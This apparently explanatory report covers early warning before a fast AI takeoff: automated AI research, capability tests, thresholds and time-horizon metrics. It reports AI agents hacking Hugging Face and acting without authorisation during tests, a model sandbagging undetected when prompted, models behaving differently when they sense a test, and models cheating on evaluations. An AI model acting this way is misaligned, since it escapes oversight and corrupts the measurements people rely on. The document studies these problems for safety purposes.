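# Early warning and transparency requirements before a fast AI takeoff

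## What is a fast AI takeoff, and what would count as early warning?

In a fast AI takeoff, progress in artificial intelligence would become far faster than it is today within months or a few years. Nobody has observed one. The main route researchers consider is the automation of AI research. AI systems already write much of the code at the companies that build them, and if they took over most of the research, each generation might help to produce the next one sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that would compress years of advances into months or less. They contrast this with the last few years, when progress was rapid but largely steady.

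An early warning is a sign that somebody recognises soon enough to act on. The lead time is the period between that recognition and the event. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates why lead time matters by imagining the last hundred years compressed into ten. The paper considers faster progress across technology, not only in AI. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Inventions arrive faster, but people still need to sleep, read and argue, and many institutions still keep to rigid schedules. Those institutions could use a few months' notice to prepare decisions that they could not make well in 20 minutes.

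### How AI could speed up the making of AI

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, such as writing code or choosing experiments. The degree of automation ranges from completing lines of code for a human programmer to taking a research question and returning with results several days later.

If a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) trains a model that does research about as well as an expert employee, it can run many copies of that model at once. How many depends on its compute, the computing power it has for training models, running them and carrying out experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate the number from two figures. OpenAI alone can generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of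 AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end is two million, compared with the thousands of researchers whom frontier companies employ now. It also assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, and that a day's worth of model output will then equal a day of expert work.

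The copies look for software improvements: better algorithms, data, code and ways of organising research. If an improvement reduces the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run more copies. If it makes training more efficient, the developer gets a more capable model from the same amount of compute, and the new model can do research tasks the old one couldn't. Either way, the next round of research begins with a larger or more capable workforce, which then works on building its own successor.

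Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and this feedback loop has not led to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ because machines could do much more of the work. While people still carry out most of the research, a better model speeds up one part of it and the rest goes on at human speed. As AI takes over more tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the whole. If AI did all of the research, they estimate, efficiency gains at the current rate would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

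The loop could also run through hardware, since better chips speed up AI research too, but it would run slowly because manufacturing and construction cycles take years. With software, a developer can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. A change that halves the compute needed to run a model also doubles the number of copies that can run on existing chips. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone, though they add that AI-driven improvements in hardware would make one more likely.

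None of this guarantees that the loop speeds up. Easy discoveries run out, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Experiments need compute and data, and better software does not by itself add chips. Some tasks may resist automation and delay everything else. Other steps take time regardless of researchers' skill, because a frontier training run can last three months or more. Economists use a number called the returns to research effort to describe one part of this problem, which is whether growing research effort can outpace the rising difficulty of discoveries. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. On their reading, the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that an explosion would require, but newer systems are probably getting close.

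### What the warning would be about

People who ask for early warning sometimes have different events in mind. Some worry about a sudden dangerous capability in one model, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems or to give usable instructions for a biological weapon. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, pointed out that a developer can produce such a model unintentionally, because models pick up abilities in training that their makers did not foresee. Abilities can also go unnoticed after training. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when they prompted it to reason step by step. So a capability can look sudden either because the model changed or because someone found the right way to test for it.

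A rise in the share of research done by AI is a different sort of event, since it concerns a company rather than a model and builds up over months. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that benchmarks may not reflect how much automation takes place in practice, so test scores are a poor substitute for these figures. The share matters for speed because it determines how much of the research a better model can accelerate. It also matters for control, because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice a fault and may in time lose the expertise to recognise one.

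Another sign is a rising pace of progress, which is the takeoff itself or its early stage. An observer needs several measurements over time to tell a real acceleration from one unusually good quarter, and by then the takeoff is already under way. A warning based on pace alone would therefore tend to come late.

Any of these can happen without the others. A model could become alarmingly good at hacking in a year of otherwise steady progress. AI could write nearly all the code at a company while progress stays level, because compute still limits experiments. Or progress could speed up because a company bought many more chips, with little help from automated researchers. The three overlap in AI development, though, which Shevlane and colleagues list as one of nine dangerous capabilities, alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. The ability to build new AI systems from scratch would be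 dangerous in itself, and it would also increase the share of research that AI carries out and perhaps, after that, the pace of progress.

### The parts of a warning system

A village on a river that floods can get early warning from a bridge upstream. The height of the water there is the indicator, a quantity that people track because a change in it may signal danger. A bridge keeper can see it. A red line on the pier marks the threshold, the level at which a response is due, and the villagers have agreed beforehand to walk up to the church on the hill when the water reaches the line. The arrangement fails if any part is missing. Without a keeper, nobody in the village hears that the water is rising. If there is no line, the keeper can't tell when to wake people, and if there is no plan, the villagers wake up but don't know where to go.

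For AI, the indicator might be a model's score on a test of hacking skill, the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems, or the rate at which training becomes more efficient. Finding something to measure is probably the easier part. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) propose that governments build their own capacity to measure AI. They see a natural way for this plan to fail, in which a government funds a measuring body that never quite connects to the officials who make decisions. The threshold also needs thought in advance. Shevlane and colleagues ask for tests that cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow a capability as it approaches a dangerous level, before it gets there. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have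 to prepare their responses beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

### Where the first evidence would appear

The hardest part of early warning to supply is an observer, because the developments to watch for happen inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Every frontier model is deployed internally first. The company decides how long its staff use the model before customers do, and it may never release it.

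Stix and colleagues give a commercial reason to expect more of this. Researchers' work is the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a model that can do it may be worth more for improving the next model than for answering customers' questions. A company that is ahead can use such a model to extend its lead, while a public release would show competitors what it has. They think it likely that companies will use a growing number of their most capable systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. This forecast is based on incentives, and companies also have strong reasons to sell what they build. But even an ordinary delay between first internal use and release would matter in a takeoff, when a few months might bring as much progress as years did before.

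The public usually learns about AI models after release, when journalists review products, customers complain, and academics run benchmarks on the models they can access. By then, the company has already used the model for research. Chan and colleagues conclude that substantial automation could occur without outsiders seeing it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if governments have no insight into development, a company could train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

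AI systems that a company uses only internally can also cause harm outside it. Chan and colleagues describe a case that involved no product launch, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

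### From Good's essay to the 2026 paper

People described runaway AI long before anyone proposed watching for it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins its account of this idea with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, described a mechanism in 1959 and some years later named it an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965, imagines a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an intelligence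 explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quotes both remarks in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and objects that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. No one built one by the end of the century, which does not refute Good's mechanism but is a reason to want measurements as well as arguments.

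Proposals for measurement came much later. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark listed early warning among the uses of government monitoring. Their proposal relied mostly on public information: published papers, benchmark results, commercially available systems, and estimates of the compute behind them. They said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property, but acknowledged that firms might share confidential information about emerging security threats.

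Two years later, Shevlane and colleagues, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shifted attention to individual models. They proposed that developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to look for abilities that could cause extreme harm. Before a large training run, the developer would test earlier and smaller models for signs of trouble and try to forecast the large model's results. It would test again at intervals during the run, and delay or pause training if the results were sufficiently worrying. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) gave the approach a catchier name. The proposal mentions internal deployment in only one sentence, at the end of its discussion of release.

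In May 2024, Google DeepMind adopted the idea in its safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would re-test a model after every six-fold increase in training compute or three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and use early warning evaluations to cover the time between tests. Google DeepMind (2024) also described methods for judging how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. These measures address dangerous capabilities in a single model, but provide little information about how much of a company's research AI is doing or how fast the company's work as a whole is progressing.

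Those questions are central to the paper that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Bengio and Clark again, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Several of them work at the companies they want governments to watch, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack and a stake in the rules. They set three priorities for policymakers: gaining visibility into the automation of AI research, finding ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing for its effects. The paper recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report on their internal research, which is a long way from Clark's position in 2021.

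The 2026 paper uses "could" where Good wrote "unquestionably", and Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that it treats the event as far from certain. The paper also leaves open how anyone would recognise the beginning of an intelligence explosion. The reports it calls for should help to detect the onset, but according to a note in the paper, a precise definition is "tricky" and left for future work.

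The paper does name one necessary condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems become good enough to keep speeding up progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. That would be hard to observe because developers keep adding staff and chips, and an examiner would have to work out how fast progress would have gone without those additions. Until someone settles on a definition, a threshold has to use something easier to measure, such as a test score or the share of research that AI carries out, and experts who see the same result can disagree about how far off the explosion is.

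## Can tests reveal a dangerous capability before a model is used?

A test score is probably the easiest measure to get early among those a threshold could use. Testers give a model tasks that resemble parts of a harmful act and record how far it gets. Much of the recent experience comes from computer hacking, where software can check whether a break-in worked. Models have improved at hacking so quickly that testers keep running out of hard tasks.

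### How a capability evaluation works

Testers begin with a threat scenario, an account of who might do harm and which part of the work a model could take over. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes this step for cyber-attacks. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced flaws that are useful in practice, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or stay hidden.

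Testers then choose tasks to stand in for those skills, since they can't try the model out on a real hospital. OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It used CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, to test whether the model could repeatedly find and exploit real flaws in web applications. To test complete attacks, it built a cyber range, an imitation computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step operation.

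A test's result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI gave its model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and let it try each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times, because an attacker needs only one success. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI scored single attempts because it wanted to measure consistency. Refusals can also affect results. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model, declined or only partly answered 30% of the questions in a biology test, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes.

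A score means little until testers compare it with something, often human performance. For one set of laboratory problems, OpenAI's indicative threshold is 36.4%, the score at the 80th percentile of a group of experts with doctorates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes another approach, the "human uplift" experiment, in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025). Some participants attempt steps of a dangerous task with a model and others with ordinary tools such as search engines, and the threshold is a specified difference in performance between the groups.

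Finally, tests need a safety margin, because they cover only part of what an attacker might do and a model can improve before anyone tests it again. The alarm should therefore go off below the level of capability that testers consider dangerous. OpenAI calls its alarm levels for cyber capability "canary thresholds". It regards passing all of them as necessary but not sufficient for a dangerous level of skill. It still applies safeguards when a model passes them all, because it can no longer rule that level out.

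### What the timing of a test changes

Testing during training gives a developer the most options, because the developer can stop before the dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* explains why a government might want that much notice. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it might be unable to prove to a rival state that no copy survived.

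Early tests are done on an unfinished model, and later training and better tools can both increase what it can do. Even two late versions can differ. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, so a developer that continues training a model has to test it again.

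Testing a model before internal deployment protects the company's own systems and anything outside the company that those systems can reach. OpenAI introduced such a check for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that examines whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. This evaluation can block internal use. A period of restricted use follows before more staff can use the model.

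If a developer waits until just before release to test a model, it may already have used the model in its own research for months. METR points out that the later a developer learns of an unexpected dangerous capability, the longer that capability may remain unsecured. Someone could steal the model before the company knows it needs stronger protection.

Testers have to contain a model before they know how dangerous it is, because it can do harm during the test itself. To measure a model's maximum ability, testers commonly switch off the developer's filters, and some give the model internet access. AISI did both in a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, and the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI then had to work with the software platform GitHub to remove what one agent had left behind. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also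 being tested at the time.

### What the British government measured

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. It bases its main trend on short, self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's success rates, it calculates an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

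In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated break.

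By then, the test had become too easy to show the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and the model solved all six every time. Most tests eventually become too easy. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often do so within two years of release.

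AISI's harder test is a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

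The simulated network has no defenders, though, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of more realistic simulations, frontier systems could exploit real flaws and move through networks resembling a company's. But they lost track of what they were doing in long attacks, gave very different results from one run to the next, and left warning signs when they faced defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, which AISI is now building.

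AISI made its 4.7-month estimate internally in February 2026 and published it in May, so people inside government could have acted on it about three months before the public saw it. AISI also tested Mythos Preview before deployment, but outsiders read the results only after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

For most organisations, the useful part of the warning concerned other models. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A test of the best closed model therefore gives some idea of what attackers will be able to run several months later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses a joint British and American assessment, from July, of the open-weight model Kimi K3, and judges that autonomous break-ins to weakly defended company networks are no longer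 confined to a few closed models. The assessment came little more than three months after Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulation.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for cyber skill. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

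OpenAI gave a general warning before it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that the company expected some upcoming models might reach High. OpenAI gave the more specific notice on 5 February 2026, the day it launched the model, without claiming to be certain that the model had reached High.

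The change of label didn't reflect a large change in skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on the capture-the-flag challenges, and only slightly better on CVE-Bench, at 90% compared with 87%. But the predecessor had fallen short on consistency, and the new model was the first to pass all three tests. The security company Irregular tested the new model separately. Its *Model Evaluation* describes the model as materially similar to earlier ones. The model didn't complete any of Irregular's attack scenarios from beginning to end. Because a threshold gives only a yes or a no, gradual improvement can look like a jump to anyone who reads only the designations.

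The evidence for the Critical level looks more like a real change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation.

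Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models must turn known flaws into working attacks. Because a model may have seen older flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

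These results are stronger than anything in the February document, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far the skill would carry over to power grids or banks, and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

The test revealed the capability before Astra's release to customers on 3 September, but after OpenAI staff had begun using the model. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so such activities were already under way. The public learned of the concern almost as soon as OpenAI's leadership did, through a first announcement 27 days before the release. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further testing.

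### Do dangerous abilities appear suddenly?

Testers can watch abilities approach a threshold if they grow gradually, but if they appear all at once, a test may show nothing until it is too late. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. They called such abilities emergent, because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

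Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets credit for a sum only when every digit is correct, it can get steadily better at individual digits while its score stays near zero. When the three researchers gave partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

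The same arithmetic applies to an attack with many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes the whole attack with probability *p*³², which is about 3% if *p* is 90% and about 52% if *p* is 98%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but the example shows how a modest gain in reliability could look like a new ability.

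AISI's simulation is a recent example, because AISI reported both completed takeovers and partial progress. No model completed a takeover until Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was already getting halfway through the steps, so counting steps would have given useful warning in this case.

A capability can be dangerous even if it develops along a smooth curve, because the harm to a company whose network is attacked depends on whether the attack succeeds. Smooth averages can also hide irregular progress on particular tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A forecaster may therefore predict average performance well and still be wrong about the specific skill that makes a model dangerous.

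Researchers still dispute whether the models of spring 2026 made a real leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. The matching results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but a weaker reason to doubt that frontier capabilities had jumped, since AISI found both models well above its earlier trends. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the models' skill, because companies restrict what the public can do with them.

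### Why a capable model can score low

Testers can miss an ability if they give a model too little compute. An AI agent uses tokens as it plans, tries things and corrects its mistakes, and most tests stop it after a fixed number of tokens. This limit mattered less when models soon got stuck anyway, but now it can determine the result. AISI found that no model could complete "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated cyber time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI's published doubling time of 4.7 months comes from tests with the 2.5 million token cap.

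McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually score higher when they have more tokens to spend. They recommend that testers report performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound. Results at low budgets suggest what a poor attacker could do, and results at high budgets suggest what a well-funded one could do. This approach addresses the problem well but is expensive, because AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work.

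Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would be harder to deal with. A model might recognise that a high score would lead to restrictions and do worse on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to do so. This shows that the model is able to sandbag, but not that it would do so unprompted, and OpenAI says that its findings rest largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, the result weakens the common safeguard of reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to underperform.

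The best response to possible underperformance is probably to use several kinds of evidence. Testers can train a model further on correct solutions to see whether this reveals a hidden skill, or compare its test results with the work it does for the company's own staff. A model that regularly finds serious flaws for engineers but finds none during a cyber test would deserve a closer look. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting underperformance, so researchers are at least looking for better ones.

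A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers varied this awareness and found that it made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the test.

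That experiment tested how a model behaves, not how capable it is. A model that knows it is in a hacking test may still hack as well as it can, and this awareness lowers its capability score only if it also has a reason to hold back. Test awareness matters more when a developer wants to know whether a highly capable model is safe to use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when they couldn't solve their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be right. On 9 September, OpenAI added to its system card that observing no failures does not establish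 that a model is reliable in other settings.

Making tests more realistic is difficult. AISI took precautions when it placed an agent in an isolated test environment, but the agent still identified the organisation by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to review what a model did as well as count its successes.

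### When test questions differ from the real work

In biology, even an honest and well-elicited score may measure the wrong thing. Making a dangerous virus takes weeks of skilled laboratory work, while most tests consist of questions. The choice of questions alone can also decide whether a model seems better than an expert. Every model that OpenAI tested scored above the median expert on one set of virology troubleshooting problems, but below the median expert on another set about errors in published laboratory procedures.

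In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested how much AI models help people with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together represent the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One might have expected the models to help much more, given their benchmark scores.

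The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI because so few people in either group finished. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a large effect on a narrower question. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus as those with the internet alone. The findings are compatible because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

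The practical difficulty for early warning is speed. Testers can put biology questions to every new version of a model, so the questions are useful for early warning, but a high score doesn't show how much a novice would achieve using the model. The trial came closer to answering that, but it ran from June to August 2025 and its results weren't published until February 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had each released several newer models.

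## Which measurements would show that AI research is speeding up?

AI models have improved quickly for years, so a record test score is no evidence that progress is speeding up. If a quantity doubles every six months, it grows exponentially but at a constant pace. The pace rises only if the next doubling takes five months, say, and the one after that four. Observers can see such a change only if they measure the same thing in the same way each time.

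*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics that could help show whether AI research is speeding up. Some measure what models can do in research, others how much of the research they do, and others how fast results improve. In the simplest case, these change in that order: a model becomes able to do a task, staff hand the task over, and results arrive sooner. But many of the metrics record automation that has already happened, so there may be little time left to act once they look worrying.

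### What models can do

The earliest sign would probably come from research benchmarks, because a developer can run them before its staff rely on a new model. These benchmarks use tasks from an AI researcher's job. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software projects, and PaperBench tests whether it can reproduce published research from scratch. The result is usually the share of tasks completed, or a comparison with human experts on the same tasks.

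Most of these tasks are software engineering. They have clear goals, whereas a researcher often has to decide which questions are worth testing. Answers can also leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Chan and colleagues conclude that rising scores show automation is getting closer but may not show how far away it is.

Benchmarks also become too easy, and scores on the replacement can't be compared with scores on the old test. METR solved this with the time horizon, which puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale and which AISI also applies to hacking. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR combined three sets of tasks. One set contains 66 single steps that each take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, and another contains problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

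METR has models attempt the tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. With *t* for the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If a task takes a person *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of *h* when *β* is 1, since 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8. METR's readings for Claude Mythos Preview have roughly that ratio, at about 4 hours for 80% success and at least 16 for 50%. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in a few minutes.

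*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates of the 50% horizon: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, but it doubled twice in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which looks like a clear acceleration.

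The last step is much less certain than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon's doubling time after GPT-5 was about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. This measurement therefore couldn't have shown an observer in February whether progress had sped up.

### How a gauge reaches its limit

The interval is wide because a good estimate of the horizon requires tasks that the model fails. METR locates the 50% point between tasks that a model nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails, and the best models had begun to complete almost every task. The tasks used for the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR introduced a revised set in January 2026 but acknowledged at the time that this set, too,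 contained relatively few tasks beyond the latest models (METR, 2026). Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so chance successes on two or three of them can move the estimate by many hours.

Cheating can also make time-horizon estimates unreliable, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours if cheated tasks counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under another counting method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR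 considered none of these figures reliable. Its experts therefore had to rely on other evidence to judge that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

METR extended the scale in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months. The difference is small given the measure's wide margins of error, and METR had also changed the tasks.

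METR's new tasks probably matter more than its updated time horizon. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes some that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is slow to confirm or hard to define. If that is true of choosing a research direction, the time horizon on coding tasks could keep doubling while the pace of research still depends on people.

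Critics doubted the time horizon well before it reached its ceiling. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human completion times from a very small and biased sample. He also notes that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledges. A computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require the model to use scarce resources sparingly.

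Figures from inside the companies support part of this criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares two figures for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. One is predicted from benchmark results, and the other comes from research tasks that AI does for company staff. The prediction is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

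Naam finds that the gap has grown from month to month. If so, the benchmark could show a rapid acceleration when the research itself is accelerating much less. A constant gap would do little harm to early warning, because the doubling time would still be right even if every horizon were 30 times too long. Naam's comparison is uncertain, because it relies on an extrapolated horizon and adjusts OpenAI's data for flawed tasks and tools.

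### Comparing AI with people

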